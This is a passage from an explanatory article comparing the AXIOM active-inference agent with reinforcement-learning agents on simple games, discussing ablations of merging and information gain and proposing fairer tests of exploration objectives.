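| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM was far ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but its average was lower than both rivals' averages in Cross and Drive. However, the paper states that it matched or beat both rivals in every game.

Much of AXIOM's advantage probably comes from its assumptions about objects. Heins and colleagues designed the games with single-coloured objects that move along continuous paths, so they fit its assumptions. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn such regularities from the pixels. In games where they seemed to have learned nothing after 10,000 steps, they improved with more training.

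Merging lets the agent generalise from single events. If a ball hits the bottom of the screen in a few places and brings a penalty each time, merging those events lets the agent predict a penalty anywhere along the bottom. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's average rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers also built in how close two objects must be to affect each other. They acknowledge that they engineered its core assumptions and hope that later agents will discover their own.

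### Changing only the objective

Removing information gain from AXIOM comes close to a fair test of the two theories, because the model and the method of learning stay the same. The reduced agent still learns by reducing free energy but chooses its actions by predicted reward, which makes it a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Its average was higher than the full agent's in eight games out of ten, though information gain helped in Bounce. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are large. Heins and colleagues explain that the information term can draw the agent towards informative events that carry penalties.

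These scores count all the reward earned during learning, so they penalise exploration that raises reward only later. Suppose one agent explores for 5,000 steps without reward and then earns 0.05 per step, while another earns 0.03 per step from the start. After 10,000 steps, the explorer has 250 points and the other agent has 300, although the explorer now plays better. A fairer test would also pause learning at intervals and measure how well each version plays without exploring. It would report how many steps each version needed to reach a given standard, instead of comparing them at a single cut-off.

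The test would need several versions of one agent, all with the same model, starting knowledge, planning method and number of steps. One would maximise reward alone, and another would maximise reward plus information gain. The experimenter would tune the weight on information gain using one set of games, then test it on others, including some where exploring reduces reward and some where the agent cannot succeed without exploring. Rewriting the reward as a preference would not give a different agent to compare, since Da Costa and colleagues showed that the two can lead to the same choices.

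Another version would receive no reward and try only to keep its observations familiar, as SMiRL did with an ordinary DQN learner in Tetris. Its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as familiar, and use reward only to score it. If it learned a range of games in fewer steps than the reward-driven version, the objective would probably be the reason. The result would still depend on whether staying safe in those games also keeps the screen predictable.

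For living cultures, the closest equivalent is the comparison of matched regular and irregular pulses described earlier. Testing whether cultures learn faster than software is a separate problem. For Pong, the software would need the same information as the cultures about where the ball is relative to the paddle, and the software tested should include a model-based learner and a simple table. With eight relative positions and three moves, the table would contain only 24 values to learn.
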